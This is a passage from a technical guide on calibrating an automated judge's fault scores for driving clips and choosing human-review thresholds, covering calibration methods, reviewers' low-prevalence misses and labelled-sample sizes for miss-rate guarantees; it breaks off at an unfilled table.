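Calibration matters when a team sets the threshold from costs. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) explain in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that a team with well-calibrated scores can choose the best threshold for any balance of costs. In the running example, where a missed fault costs as much as 100 reviews, that threshold is 1%. At that threshold, two judges that rank clips equally well can send different numbers of clips to review if their calibration errors differ.

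The overconfident judge doubles its log-odds, which pushes high scores towards 1 and low scores towards 0. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at 50% and negative below that. A clip with a 9.1% chance of being faulty has log-odds of −2.3, which the judge doubles to −4.6, giving a score of 1%. Because the review threshold is 1%, the judge sends only clips whose true chance of being faulty is at least 9.1%. A clip with a true chance of 1% scores 0.01% and is not sent for review.

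The other judge is calibrated for the wrong prevalence. Its probabilities would be right in a test set like DriveJudge's, where 23.3% of the samples are faulty. Only 1% of the clips here are faulty, so its odds of a fault are about 30 times too high at every raw score.

| Judge | Clips reviewed | Faults missed | Sum of unreviewed scores | Total cost | Threshold that selects the right 1,655 clips |
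|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 1,655 | 16 | 16 | 3,241 | 1% |
| Overconfident | 201 | 56 | 2 | 5,792 | 0.01% |
| Wrong prevalence | 7,610 | 0.3 | 10 | 7,644 | 23.3% |

The overconfident judge cuts the workload from 83 hours to 10 but misses 40 more faults. The team may well mistake the short queue for a success, especially since 22% of the clips in it are faulty. The wrong-prevalence judge misses almost no faults but requires 380 hours of review. This error is safer if the team has those hours. In practice, the team would probably notice the impossible workload at once, but nobody would see the faults that the overconfident judge leaves out of the queue.

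The fourth column matters if a team wants to forecast its missed faults. If the scores are calibrated, the sum of the unreviewed clips' scores is the expected number of faulty clips among them. For the overconfident judge, the sum is 2, but the true number is 56. A team could use labelled clips to choose the best threshold and still get this forecast wrong, because the forecast depends on the values of the scores, not just their order.

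### One threshold for several judges or scenarios

Calibration also matters if clips from different sources share a threshold. Suppose the calibrated judge scores half of the running example's clips and the overconfident judge scores the other half. A shared threshold of 1% sends about 930 clips to review and misses 36 faults. If both judges were on the same scale, reviewing the same number of clips would miss only 26. Calibration also matters when review capacity is fixed, because correcting one judge changes how its clips rank against the other judge's, even though its own clips stay in the same order.

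A single judge has the same problem if its calibration varies between kinds of clip. In the study by Mammen and colleagues, Qwen3.5 had an ECE of 0.215 on driving-theory questions, 0.495 on nuScenes and 0.531 on questions about distances and directions. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* reports that Qwen2.5-VL was overconfident on general questions about images, while the much smaller SmolVLM2 was underconfident on another test, where it was right 92.2% of the time with most of its confidence scores between 0.37 and 0.63. Their ECEs were almost the same, 0.443 and 0.431, because ECE does not show whether scores are too high or too low.

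*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the required threshold can vary between benchmarks. Its system for evaluating text uses a cheap judge called JEV, accepts JEV's confident verdicts and sends the rest to GPT-6. To stay within half a percentage point of GPT-6's accuracy, the system could accept all of JEV's verdicts on one benchmark, but needed a threshold of 0.8 on another and 0.99 on a third, where it sent 90% of cases to GPT-6. The threshold a fleet needs could similarly differ between motorways, junctions and cyclists. The fleet operator can either calibrate the scores within each group or tune a separate threshold for each.

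### Repairing the scores

A wrong prevalence is the easiest error to repair, because the correction needs only two numbers. If the scores assume a prevalence of π₀ and the real one is π:

corrected odds = stated odds × [π / (1 − π)] ÷ [π₀ / (1 − π₀)]

The odds of a probability p are p / (1 − p). In the example, the assumed prevalence of 23.3% corresponds to odds of 0.304, and the real prevalence of 1% to odds of 0.0101. The correction therefore divides every clip's odds by about 30. A score of 23.3% becomes 1%, and a score of 90% becomes 23%. The 1% threshold then selects the right 1,655 clips. Raising the threshold to 23.3% without correcting the scores would select the same clips.

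*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) derives the correction from Bayes' rule. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) notes that the problem often arises because a dataset over-represents a rare class. Labelled driving clips are likely to over-represent faulty driving, since teams collect faulty clips on purpose. Calibrating on such a set can cause the error. The scores will look perfect on the labelled clips, but 7,610 clips will go to review in service unless the team also corrects for prevalence.

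The formula assumes that faulty clips look the same in both places, and that sound clips do too. That assumption would be doubtful for scores fitted to DriveJudge's test set, where even the sound samples had broken a driving rule. Ordinary sound driving probably gets lower scores than those samples, and changing the prevalence does not account for that difference.

Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues introduced for calibration, divides the judge's log-odds by a number T. Values of T above 1 pull scores towards 50%, and values below 1 push them away from it. Setting T to 2 fully corrects the overconfident judge's scores. But a score of 50% stays at 50% whatever the temperature, so temperature scaling cannot correct for a wrong prevalence. It also cannot correct the scores of 0.60 in the first table, because only 40% of those clips were faulty and no temperature moves a score across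 50%.

Platt scaling adds a shift:

corrected log-odds = a × stated log-odds + b

With a = 0.5 and b = 0, it corrects the overconfident judge, and with a = 1 and b = −3.4, it corrects the wrong prevalence. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) uses this form, which works on log-odds. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) applies the same curve directly to the probability. That version works poorly for rare faults, because 0.001 and 0.0001 are so close together that they get almost the same corrected value.

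Isotonic regression assumes only that the chance of a fault never falls as the score rises. It sorts the labelled clips by score and pools neighbouring groups wherever the higher-scoring group has a smaller share of faulty clips. In the first table, the shares rise from 0.04 to 0.20 to 0.40, so they become the corrected scores. If 15 of the 30 clips in the middle group were faulty instead of six, their share would be 0.50, higher than the top group's 0.40. The method would then pool the two groups and give all 50 clips a score of 0.46.

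| Method | What the team fits | Data needed | New ties? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence correction | Nothing, if both prevalences are known | An estimate of each prevalence | No |
| Temperature scaling | One number | Labelled clips that the judge did not train on | No |
| Platt scaling | Two numbers | The same | No, if a is above zero |
| Isotonic regression | A series of steps | More labelled clips, with faulty ones across the range of scores | Yes |

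For the last three methods, Guo and colleagues assume that the labelled data come from the same distribution as the data the model will score. *Calibration Meets Reality* (2025) adds that Platt scaling can work with less data if its curve has the right shape, while isotonic regression tends to overfit small samples.

Ties are a particular problem when faults are rare. Suppose a team fits isotonic regression to 1,000 labelled clips, ten of them faulty. Every clip that scores below the lowest-scoring faulty one gets a probability of exactly zero. In the running example, this group would typically contain about two-thirds of all clips and roughly 6% of the faulty ones. *Beyond ECE* (2026) shows that such ties can change the AUC, while Platt scaling leaves it unchanged. A team that reviews the highest-ranked clips first until its review hours run out can keep the original order by breaking ties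 with the raw scores.

Published results do not show that any of these methods always helps. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images in 100 categories, Guo and colleagues used 5,000 labelled images to cut one network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% with temperature scaling and to 5.0% with isotonic regression. In *EV9V* (2026), a test on heart-ultrasound videos, two models were slightly overconfident and needed temperatures above 1, while a third was underconfident and needed 0.72. After scaling, all three had ECEs between 1.6% and 2.6%, but an alternative calibration measure got slightly worse for one of them.

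Li and colleagues had less success with small labelled samples. They fitted temperatures of 0.65, 2.15 and 4.45 for JEV on three benchmarks. On new cases, the correction improved the probabilities for one benchmark and worsened them for the other two, whose samples held only 64 and 32 pairs of answers. Manokhin and Grønhaug found that Platt scaling lowered log-loss by almost 10% on average, but improved it in only 49.8% of their comparisons. Some of the strongest classifiers got worse, perhaps partly because holding back data for calibration left less for training. A team should therefore test any correction on labelled clips that were not used to fit it.

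The labels also limit what calibration can achieve. On a factuality benchmark, JEV at first had a better Brier score than GPT-6, 0.196 against 0.213. When Li and colleagues used human corrections on 240 of the answers, GPT-6 had the better score, 0.032 against 0.062. If reviewers overlook faults in the clips they label, even a score that fits those labels perfectly will understate the risk.

### Errors near the threshold

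Expected calibration error (ECE) averages over all the scores, but a threshold depends on a narrow range of them. In the running example, the overconfident judge has an ECE of about 0.008, which most researchers would consider excellent, while the wrong-prevalence judge has an ECE of 0.11. Choosing by ECE would favour the overconfident judge, even though it misses 56 faults.

The error looks small because the scores near a 1% threshold are small. Giving a clip 0.01% instead of 1% changes its score by only about one percentage point, but it can remove the clip from the queue. With 15 bins of equal width, the lowest bin runs from 0 to 6.7% and would hold 97% of the calibrated judge's clips, including those on both sides of the threshold. *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026) also reports a measure whose bins each hold the same number of cases, which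 shows more detail at low scores. But even if a team labelled all 10,000 clips, the bin containing the threshold would hold only about seven faulty ones.

The available measurements on driving data are too coarse to support a 1% threshold. *Calibrated and Resource-Aware Super-Resolution for Reliable Driver Behavior Analysis* (Shihab, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested models that watch the driver for behaviour such as drowsiness or phone use. Expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 5.8% to 12.3% on images of 24 drivers, and was 7.4% and 8.2% for two of the methods on real dashcam footage. With an average gap of six points, clips that score 1% could be faulty 1% or 5% of the time.

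*Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026) shows where calibration errors occur in models that predict whether a driver is about to change lanes. The errors were below 10% even before correction. They were clearest for probabilities between 0.2 and 0.4, where drivers changed lanes more often than predicted. This could lead to bad choices with a threshold of 0.3, but would hardly affect choices with a threshold of 0.01.

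Flores and colleagues argue that a score needs to be calibrated only at the threshold, or across a range of scores if the prevalence may change. If the share of faulty clips in the running example could rise from 1% to 3%, the score would need to be calibrated from about 0.33% to 1% on the original scale. A team cannot check this by comparing the fault rates above and below the threshold. The overconfident judge would pass that check, because 22% of the clips above its threshold are faulty, compared with only 0.6% of those below.

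A better check is to label the clips that score close to the threshold. About 154 of the overconfident judge's 10,000 clips score between 0.5% and 2%. If the scores were calibrated, one or two of these clips would be faulty, but about 14 are. Reviewing all 154 would take less than eight hours and would reveal the error.

The team should repeat the check for each important kind of clip, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose the judge gives each of 2,000 clips a 0.8% chance of being faulty. Half are from night drives and half from day drives, and 14 of the night clips and two of the day clips are faulty. Overall, 0.8% are faulty, so the score looks perfectly calibrated, and a 1% threshold sends none of them to human review. But the night clips have a 1.4% chance of being faulty, so under the team's cost rule a person should have watched all 1,000 of them.

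## What human reviewers miss

Human reviewers also overlook faults, and experiments with dashcam video suggest that they overlook a larger share when faults are rare. Lowering the threshold may therefore make reviewers miss more of the faults they are sent, because it fills the queue with clips that have no faults. Most of the calculations so far leave this out and assume that reviewers find the fault in every faulty clip they receive.

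### Rare hazards in dashcam clips

Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, showed people dashcam clips lasting a third of a second and asked after each one whether it contained a hazard, meaning an event that would require the driver to respond. In the first experiment, 16 licensed drivers aged 20 to 35 did the task on two different days. Hazards appeared in 220 of the 440 clips in one session and in 20 of the 500 in the other. Participants missed 18.2% of the hazards when half the clips contained one, and 39.7% when 4% did.

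Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. When hazards were rare, the participants became more reluctant to report them, in effect raising their own thresholds, and their false alarms fell from 8.6% to 1.4%. They did not become measurably worse at telling hazards from ordinary driving.

Four more experiments, each with new participants, varied the conditions.

| Condition | Participants | Hazard prevalence | Missed when more common | Missed when rarer |
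|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback after every clip | 16 | 50% or 4% | 18.2% | 39.7% |
| No feedback on individual clips | 16 | 50% or 4% | 23.6% | 26.6% |
| Feedback only after a missed hazard | 16 | 50% or 4% | 16.1% | 25.6% |
| Full feedback and a chance to correct each answer | 16 | 50% or 4% | 18.0% | 34.1% |
| Full feedback and rarer hazards | 32 | 10% or 1% | 36.6% | 56.9% |

The 56.9% is a rough figure, because each participant saw only five hazards in the 1% session.

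In the second row, where participants got no feedback, the difference between the two sessions was not statistically significant. This is the most encouraging result for clip review, since reviewers rarely learn straight away whether they were right. However, *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* (Song and Wolfe, 2024) reanalysed the same answers using danger ratings from 48 other drivers and found a small effect even without feedback.

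With full feedback, participants missed even the most dangerous hazards more often when hazards were rare. The miss rate rose by 12 percentage points for the most dangerous quarter of hazards, at least doubling, and by 32 points for the least dangerous quarter. When participants could correct their answers, the increase for the most dangerous quarter shrank to six points and was no longer statistically clear. Some of the worst misses were therefore probably accidental responses, which review software can reduce by letting people change a verdict before they submit it.

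### Does this apply to professional reviewers?

Professional reviewers have a much easier task than the dashcam participants, who had one forward view, no replay and a third of a second. The researchers also cut each hazard clip to end just before the driver reacted. In the driving study behind *Association of Photopic and Mesopic Contrast Sensitivity in older drivers*, each car recorded four camera views, and trained analysts watched the video when sensors picked up events such as a large change in speed. Reviewers with such tools should miss far fewer hazards, but they also have to judge how the car drove, not only whether something dangerous was on the road.

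The best evidence that rarity also affects trained people comes from medicine. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancers and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months, slowly enough to keep the share of cancers at about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases, half of which showed cancer, in a laboratory session and missed 12%. Radiologists do not get feedback after each case, so the effect may not depend on feedback as much as the dashcam results suggest. The comparison between the two settings is imperfect because the six knew that the laboratory session was a study.

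Studies show that trained video reviewers miss things, but not how much the rarity of their targets contributes to the misses. In *Work exposure and vigilance decrements in closed circuit television surveillance* (Donald, Donald and Thatcher, 2015), 42 full-time CCTV operators and 31 novices watched a 90-minute video and, as a group, detected half of the target behaviours. The study tested live surveillance, where operators can't watch anything a second time.

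In *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle*, Betschinske and Peters (2025) had three people with a background in automotive engineering watch replays of 250 events in which a simulated emergency-braking system would have acted. The reviewers were also asked to flag errors in the data. In 38 events, the recorded outlines of two road users overlapped. Individual reviewers flagged between 50% and 97% of these errors, and there was one that all three missed. The error was not especially rare, since it appeared in about 15% of the events. But looking for errors was a side task, which may explain some of the misses.

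*Potentially Critical Driving Situations During "Blue-light" Driving* (Prohn and Herbig, 2023) reports better results. Raters looked for risky moments in video from ambulances on emergency runs. In an early test, only 54.4% of the situations were found by all three raters, often because they disagreed about where one situation ended and the next began. The researchers then tightened the instructions. In the final check, there were about 245 situations, including 29 that one rater found and the other didn't. For 16 of those 29, the raters again disagreed about length. One rater overlooked the other 13, about 5% of the total, or judged them differently. A risky moment occurred every 33 seconds in these videos, so the raters had little chance to grow used to seeing nothing.

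### The combined catch rate

A team finds a fault only if the judge sends the clip to review and the reviewer then notices the fault:

faults found = faults sent to review × reviewer catch rate

In the running example, lowering the threshold from 2.0 to 0 cuts the faulty share of the queue from 18% to 2%. The next table assumes that this drop reduces the share of faults reviewers catch from 90% to 70%. These catch rates are illustrative, although Evans and colleagues also measured 70% at a prevalence of about 1%. A missed fault still counts as much as 100 reviews, but missed faults now include those that reviewers overlook.

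| Threshold | Clips reviewed | Faulty clips sent | Faulty share of queue | Assumed reviewer catch rate | Faults found | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 275 | 50 | 18% | 90% | 45 | 5,775 |
| 1.0 | 1,655 | 84 | 5% | 80% | 67 | 4,924 |
| 0 | 5,048 | 98 | 2% | 70% | 68 | 8,207 |

Lowering the threshold from 1.0 to 0 adds 3,400 reviews, which take 170 hours. It sends 14 more faulty clips to review, but the reviewers find only about one more fault in total because they catch a smaller share of faults throughout the longer queue. They miss some faults in high-scoring clips that they would have noticed in a shorter queue.

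A lower threshold could even reduce the number of faults found. In the dashcam experiments with full feedback, participants caught about 60% of hazards at 4% prevalence and 43% at 1%. If reviewers caught faults at those rates at thresholds of 1.0 and 0, they would find about 51 and 42 faults, respectively. Reviewers who can replay a clip would probably catch more. But the faulty clips that a lower threshold adds may be harder for people as well as for the judge, which would lower the catch rate further.

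The cost rule changes too. A review now prevents a miss only if the reviewer notices the fault, so the team divides the old cutoff, r / m (the cost of a review over the extra cost of a miss), by the reviewer catch rate, c:

p > r / (c × m)

In the running example, a catch rate of 70% raises the cutoff from 1% to 1.43%, which moves the raw-score threshold only from 1.0 to 1.18. But this formula assumes that the catch rate stays the same however long the queue becomes. If it falls, each added clip also makes reviewers slightly worse on all the others. The team then has to compare whole queues, and should lower the threshold only if:

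extra faults found × m > extra reviews × r

Lowering the threshold from 2.0 to 1.0 in the table passes this test because it finds one more fault for every 62 extra reviews, but lowering it from 1.0 to 0 fails because each additional fault takes roughly 3,000 extra reviews to find.

A team that still wants people to see the low-scoring clips could put them in a separate queue, so that they don't dilute the main one. About 14 of the extra 3,400 clips are faulty. Even if reviewers caught only half of these, the team would find 74 faults in total, compared with 68 from a single long queue. Nobody appears to have tested this with driving clips, but the dashcam participants behaved differently in sessions with different prevalence.

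### Planted faults and second readers

The most direct way to measure the reviewer catch rate is planting, in which the team adds unmarked clips with known faults to the ordinary queue and counts how many the reviewers report. None of the radiologists in the study by Evans and colleagues reported recognising a planted case. They learned that a case was planted only if they tried to file an abnormal report on it, and this warning kept the hospital from recalling a patient who did not exist. A fleet operator would need a similar safeguard to keep planted clips out of its bug tracker and fault statistics. The planted clips should also come from the same cars and cameras as the rest of the queue, or reviewers may learn to spot them.

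Planting could also raise the catch rate by making faults less rare. At a threshold of 0, about 450 planted clips would raise the faulty share of the queue from 2% to 10%. Reviewing them would take 23 hours, which would be worthwhile at the costs above if the catch rate rose by about five percentage points. That rise is plausible, because the dashcam miss rates at 1% and 10% prevalence differed by 20 points. In the only direct test on video, a *Security Journal* study titled *CCTV*, 73 people watched a 90-minute video from an industrial plant. Some saw a version with graphic objects inserted to keep them alert, but the objects had no statistically significant benefit. Planted driving faults might work better, because the inserted objects were not real events.

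Having a second person review clips has a clearer benefit. Suppose that reviewers at a threshold of 1.0 each catch 80% of the faults and that their errors are independent. A second review of the 275 highest-scoring clips would find eight more faults, or one for every 34 reviews. A second review of all 1,655 clips would bring the total to between 13 and 14 additional faults, or one for about every 123 reviews. Either would be a far better use of time than lowering the threshold to 0.

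Reviewers' errors are not fully independent, though. Of the 15 cancers that the radiologists missed in normal work, all six laboratory readers later found the same seven, so a second reader would probably have caught most of those. Each of the other eight was missed by at least one of the six. A second reader helps more with lapses of attention than with faults that are hard for everyone to see.

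### Shorter sessions, warnings and the judge's verdict

Donald and colleagues found that detection declined over a 90-minute session among novices and among operators who did general surveillance work, while specialists held steady for the first hour and then improved. These results don't support any particular limit on session length for clip reviewers, but a team that plants faults can check whether its own reviewers catch fewer of them late in a shift.

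Warning reviewers that people often miss rare events is easy but may not help. Kosovicheva and colleagues gave half the participants in their last experiment this warning and urged them to look carefully. It made no significant difference, although with 16 people in each group, the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest benefit. Hillstrom, Hope and Nee (2008), however, write in their advice on reviewing recorded footage that people who learn about change blindness (failing to notice changes in a scene) and common decision biases are less susceptible to them. They also recommend that reviewers work alone in a room to avoid interruptions.

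Showing reviewers the judge's verdict can lead them to rely on it too much. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, had 152 non-experts search mammograms for cancers, which were present in 10% of the images. A computer message was right about two-thirds of the time. Overall, participants missed more cancers when the computer failed to flag them, and this difference was larger when every image carried a message, including ones such as "Cancer Absent", than when only suspicious images did. A fault score of 0.02 beside a driving clip might have a similar effect, because a reviewer could read it as "almost certainly sound". The experiments had no condition without messages, so they can't show whether hiding the verdict would be better.

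A compromise is to hide the judge's score at first. In *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, painter's tape covered the part of the screen that showed whether a car's automation was on. Coders recorded the driver's behaviour, then removed the tape and recorded the state of the automation in a second pass. A clip reviewer could similarly give a verdict, see the judge's score and then revise the verdict if necessary.

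The team should keep the answers reviewers give both before and after they see the judge's verdict. In a study by Betschinske and Peters, three engineers rated each event and then saw how a set of rules had classified it. Two of them then moved closer to the rules on average. They may have been correcting mistakes or just deferring to the rules. If reviewers defer to a judge in the same way, their final answers will make it look more accurate than it is, so their first answers are safer labels for testing it.

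### Disagreement about reasonable driving

Some apparent misses are differences of opinion. In *Understanding Driving Risks using Large Language Models* (2025), two people rated the same driving scenes. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.927 on whether there was a stop sign, 0.688 on traffic density and 0.325 on visibility at the intersection. Judging whether a car drove reasonably is at least as subjective as judging visibility.

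Close passes are particularly hard for reviewers to judge. Betschinske and Peters had three engineers judge whether the braking was justified in 204 events, and all three gave the same answer in 73% of them. The rules classified 168 of the 204 events as false alarms because the car would not have hit anything. At least one engineer was neutral or disagreed in 15 of those 168, and all 15 involved passing close to another road user. The engineers saw only a bird's-eye replay, so camera footage might have settled some of these cases, but it would not settle how much room a cyclist should get.

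Researchers handle ambiguous cases in different ways. For *CoLT-Drive* (2026), three annotators listed every acceptable action in a scene and then agreed on a final list. They agreed less often on road hazards, where both staying in lane cautiously and steering around the hazard could be reasonable. In *Expert-based controllability assessment of control transitions from automated to manual driving*, three trained raters scored 66 videos of drivers taking over from automation, discussed the six on which their scores differed by more than three points, and used the average. *nuReasoning* removes cases that remain ambiguous after two experts review them. Removing them is reasonable for a benchmark, but a fleet still has to decide what to do about its ambiguous clips, and a test set without them will overstate how well both the judge and the reviewers perform.

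A team that tests reviewers by planting faulty clips should choose clips that several reviewers independently call faulty, and report results on disputed clips separately. Otherwise, a reviewer who saw a car pass half a metre from a cyclist and thought that was enough room would count as having missed the fault. A written minimum passing distance might change that reviewer's judgment, but more training in spotting hazards would not.

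## How many labelled clips a threshold needs

The running example assumes a known catch rate at every threshold, but a real team has to estimate it from labelled clips. A threshold that catches every fault in a small labelled set may miss many once deployed. The reliability of the estimate depends on the number of faulty clips in the set, because the judge can only miss a fault in a clip that has one.

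### Why a good result may be luck

Suppose a team labels 1,000 random clips, finds ten faulty ones, and sets the threshold at the lowest score among those ten. This threshold catches all ten, but on average it will miss about 9% of new faulty clips, and there is a 60% chance that its true miss rate is above 5%. The 990 sound clips give a good estimate of the review workload but don't help estimate the miss rate.

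A larger set doesn't solve the problem if the team aims exactly at its limit. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 labelled sets of 1,000 cases each. The scores followed the same two bell curves as in the running example, but about half the cases belonged to the class that mattered. For each set, they chose a threshold that kept the more serious kind of error at 5% or less on the labelled cases. Only about half of these thresholds kept the true error rate below 5%. Cross-validation, which averages the error over separate parts of the set, did no better. The overshoot would typically be about one percentage point with 500 relevant cases, but it can be much larger with ten.

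### Why 59 faulty clips

Suppose the team wants to show, with 95% confidence, that a threshold misses at most 5% of faults. A threshold that really missed 5% would catch any one faulty clip with probability 0.95, and n in a row with probability 0.95ⁿ. The team needs enough faulty clips to make such a lucky run unlikely:

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4

It therefore needs 59 faulty clips, and the threshold has to catch them all. Tong and colleagues give the same formula and the same figure. A limit of 10% would need only 29 clips, and 90% confidence in the 5% limit would need 45. (The paper prints these last two figures the wrong way round.)

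At 1% prevalence, a team would need to label about 5,900 random clips, on average, to find 59 faulty ones, which takes 295 hours at three minutes per clip. To be 95% sure of finding 59, the team would need to label about 7,200, or more if reviewers miss some faults.

Even a good threshold can fail this test. In the running example, a threshold of 0 misses only 2.3% of faults, but it would catch all 59 faulty clips only about a quarter of the time. With more faulty clips, the team can allow some misses, such as one in 93 or five in 208.

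The team can also use the labelled clips to choose the threshold, provided that it decides beforehand which clip will set it. With 59 faulty clips, the threshold is the lowest score among them. More than 5% of all faulty clips will score below this threshold only if none of the 59 came from the lowest-scoring 5%, and the chance of that is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. Tong and colleagues extend this reasoning to larger sets, where the second-lowest or sixth-lowest score can set the threshold. The table applies their method to the running example.

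| Faulty clips labelled | Random clips to label | Score that sets the threshold | Typical number sent to review, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 5,900 | Lowest | 6,090 |
| 93 | 9,300 | Second lowest | 5,440 |
| 208 | 20,800 | Sixth lowest | 4,750 |
| No limit | – | Exactly 5% below it | 3,670 |

Each row gives the same 95% confidence, but a team with few labels has to review more clips to allow for sampling error. Going from 59 to 208 faulty clips takes about 745 more hours of labelling and saves 67 hours of review per 10,000 clips. The time saved on review equals the extra labelling time after about 11 such batches, if the threshold stays valid that long.

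### Sampling more heavily from high scores

Random sampling wastes labelling effort because most clips have low scores and no fault. If the team drew only from clips that score 1.0 or more, about 1,160 labels would yield 59 faulty clips. That sample could not be used to measure how many faults a threshold of 1.0 misses, because every missed fault is in a clip that scores below 1.0.

The team can instead sample each score range at its own rate and then correct for those rates. If it labels one in three clips in some range, each faulty clip it finds there counts as three. In the running example, with a threshold of 1.0, the plan might look like this.

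| Score | Clips | Faulty clips | Share labelled | Faulty clips found, on average | Each counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 or more | 1,655 | 84 | All | 84 | 1 |
| 0 to 1.0 | 3,393 | 14 | One in three | 4.5 | 3 |
| Below 0 | 4,952 | 2 | One in ten | 0.2 | 10 |

Reviewers already watch the clips in the top row, so the plan needs only about 1,630 extra labels. Its estimate of the miss rate has a standard error of seven percentage points, about the same as with a random sample of 2,800 clips. If reviewers find five faulty clips in the middle range and none in the lowest, the estimate is 15 missed faults and a miss rate of 15 / (84 + 15), or 15%.

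The lowest range makes the estimated miss rate uncertain. A one-in-ten sample of that range will usually contain no faults, as in this example, but at 95% confidence the range could still contain up to 28, which would make the miss rate 34% instead of 15%. If the sample does contain one fault, it counts as ten and raises the estimate to 23%.

Faults that a judge cannot detect at all get scores in this range. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (Sandireddy, 2026) shows four of the worst misses by a camera-based fire detector, including a tiny fire on the horizon at sunset. All four images scored 0.00, so no useful threshold could have caught them. A team that labels few low-scoring clips may never learn that its judge misses certain kinds of fault.

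### Testing one threshold chosen in advance

An exact binomial bound turns a count of misses into the highest miss rate consistent with the labels. It works for a random sample, where every clip has equal weight. For a weighted sample, the team would have to calculate a bound for each range of scores and combine the bounds.

1. Fix the threshold before seeing the labels, for example by using last month's clips to choose it.
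2. Label random clips. Count the faulty ones, n, and how many of those the threshold misses, k.
3. Find the miss rate u at which k or fewer misses would happen only 5% of the time.
4. Use the threshold if u is within the limit.

The third step solves this equation for u:

Σ (n choose j) uʲ (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.05, summed over j from 0 to k

Suppose a threshold of 1.0 misses nine of 59 faulty clips. The observed miss rate is 15%, but u is about 25%. A team with a limit of 20% would have to reject this threshold, even though its true miss rate is 16%. More labels would bring u closer to the true rate.

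For at least 95% of the labelled sets a team might draw, u will be at or above the true miss rate. This guarantee holds only if the faulty clips are independent and come from the same kind of driving as the new clips. Twenty clips of one car having trouble at the same junction provide much less information than twenty from different drives, so it is safest to label at most one clip per drive.

### Controlling the average miss rate

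A team can use fewer faulty clips if it accepts a weaker guarantee. *Conformal prediction* methods use the rank of a new case among labelled ones, without assuming any particular distribution of scores. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) extends these methods to averages such as the expected miss rate.

1. Collect n random faulty clips and sort them from the lowest score to the highest.
2. Multiply n + 1 by the target miss rate and round down to get k.
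3. Set the threshold at the k-th lowest score. If k is 0, review everything.

With 59 faulty clips and a 5% target, k is 60 × 0.05 = 3, so the threshold is the third-lowest score. A new faulty clip is equally likely to land in any of the 60 positions among the labelled ones, and three of those positions (5%) are below the threshold. At this target, the method needs at least 19 faulty clips, which means labelling about 1,900 random clips if 1% of clips are faulty.

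*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes the general method as ordinary tuning at a slightly stricter level than the target. Here, that means counting one extra miss and one extra faulty clip:

(misses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target

The 5% is an average over all the labelled sets the team might have drawn, and any one set may give a threshold with a higher miss rate. With 59 faulty clips, there is a 43% chance that the true miss rate is above 5%, and a 6% chance that it is above 10%. With 19 faulty clips, those chances are 38% and 14%. However, the typical workload in the running example is lower, at about 3,860 clips, compared with 6,090 for the high-confidence threshold from the same 59 labels.

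Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, applied this kind of guarantee to a system that warns drivers when another car is about to get too close. About 30 examples of unsafe situations were enough for a useful 5% limit. They argue that an average guarantee suits individual drivers, who rarely face more than one collision, but is less reassuring for a company with a large fleet, whose failures may cluster. They saw little sign of such clustering in two driving datasets. A fleet also applies one threshold to every clip, so if an unlucky labelled set makes that threshold too lenient, the fleet will miss too many faults until it resets the threshold.

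Luo and colleagues also overstate how many unsafe examples the high-confidence alternative needs. Their formula requires about 600 for a 5% limit, but it is loose when misses are rare. The exact calculation requires only 59 if the threshold catches all of them.

At a fixed threshold of 0.5, one of Sandireddy's fire detectors missed 17.3% of images with fire or smoke and another missed 8.4%. Sandireddy then split 4,306 images in half at random 200 times, choosing thresholds on one half and testing them on the other. Average miss rates met every target, though the rate on a single split could be slightly over. For a 5% target, the typical thresholds were 0.277 and 0.420, so each detector needed its own.

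Both detectors missed more than 8% of the images that showed only smoke, but met the overall 5% target because they did better on the rest. The same could happen with cyclists in a driving fleet. In the earlier severity example, faulty clips with a pedestrian or cyclist near the car's path made up 0.1% of all clips. Finding 59 of them would mean labelling 59,000 random clips, or 5,900 if other sensors could pick out the clips with people near the path.

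*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) explains that conformal risk control also requires the loss to move in only one direction as the threshold changes. The judge's misses meet this condition, because lowering the threshold never removes a faulty clip from review. The number of faults that reviewers find may not meet it, because they may overlook more faults when the queue is longer. The guarantee therefore covers only whether faulty clips reach reviewers, and a team has to measure separately how many of those the reviewers catch.

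### Testing several thresholds in order

A team often wants to try many thresholds and keep the highest one that passes. But each test has up to a 5% chance of passing a threshold that is too high, and running 20 tests makes at least one such error more likely. In *IntroConformal* (2026), a method for removing false claims from the answers of vision-language models, thresholds tested individually at a 10% limit had a joint guarantee of only 17%. A simple correction is to divide the 5% among the 20 tests, but this raises the minimum number of faulty clips from 59 to 117.

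Testing in a fixed order avoids this problem. The team lists the thresholds from safest to riskiest before seeing the labels, calculates the exact binomial bound for each in turn, stops at the first that fails, and uses the last one that passed. The team can end up with a threshold that is too high only if the first such threshold on the list passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%, however long the list is.

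The table shows how this might go in the running example with 208 labelled faulty clips and a 5% limit.

| Threshold | Missed, of 208 | Upper bound on miss rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
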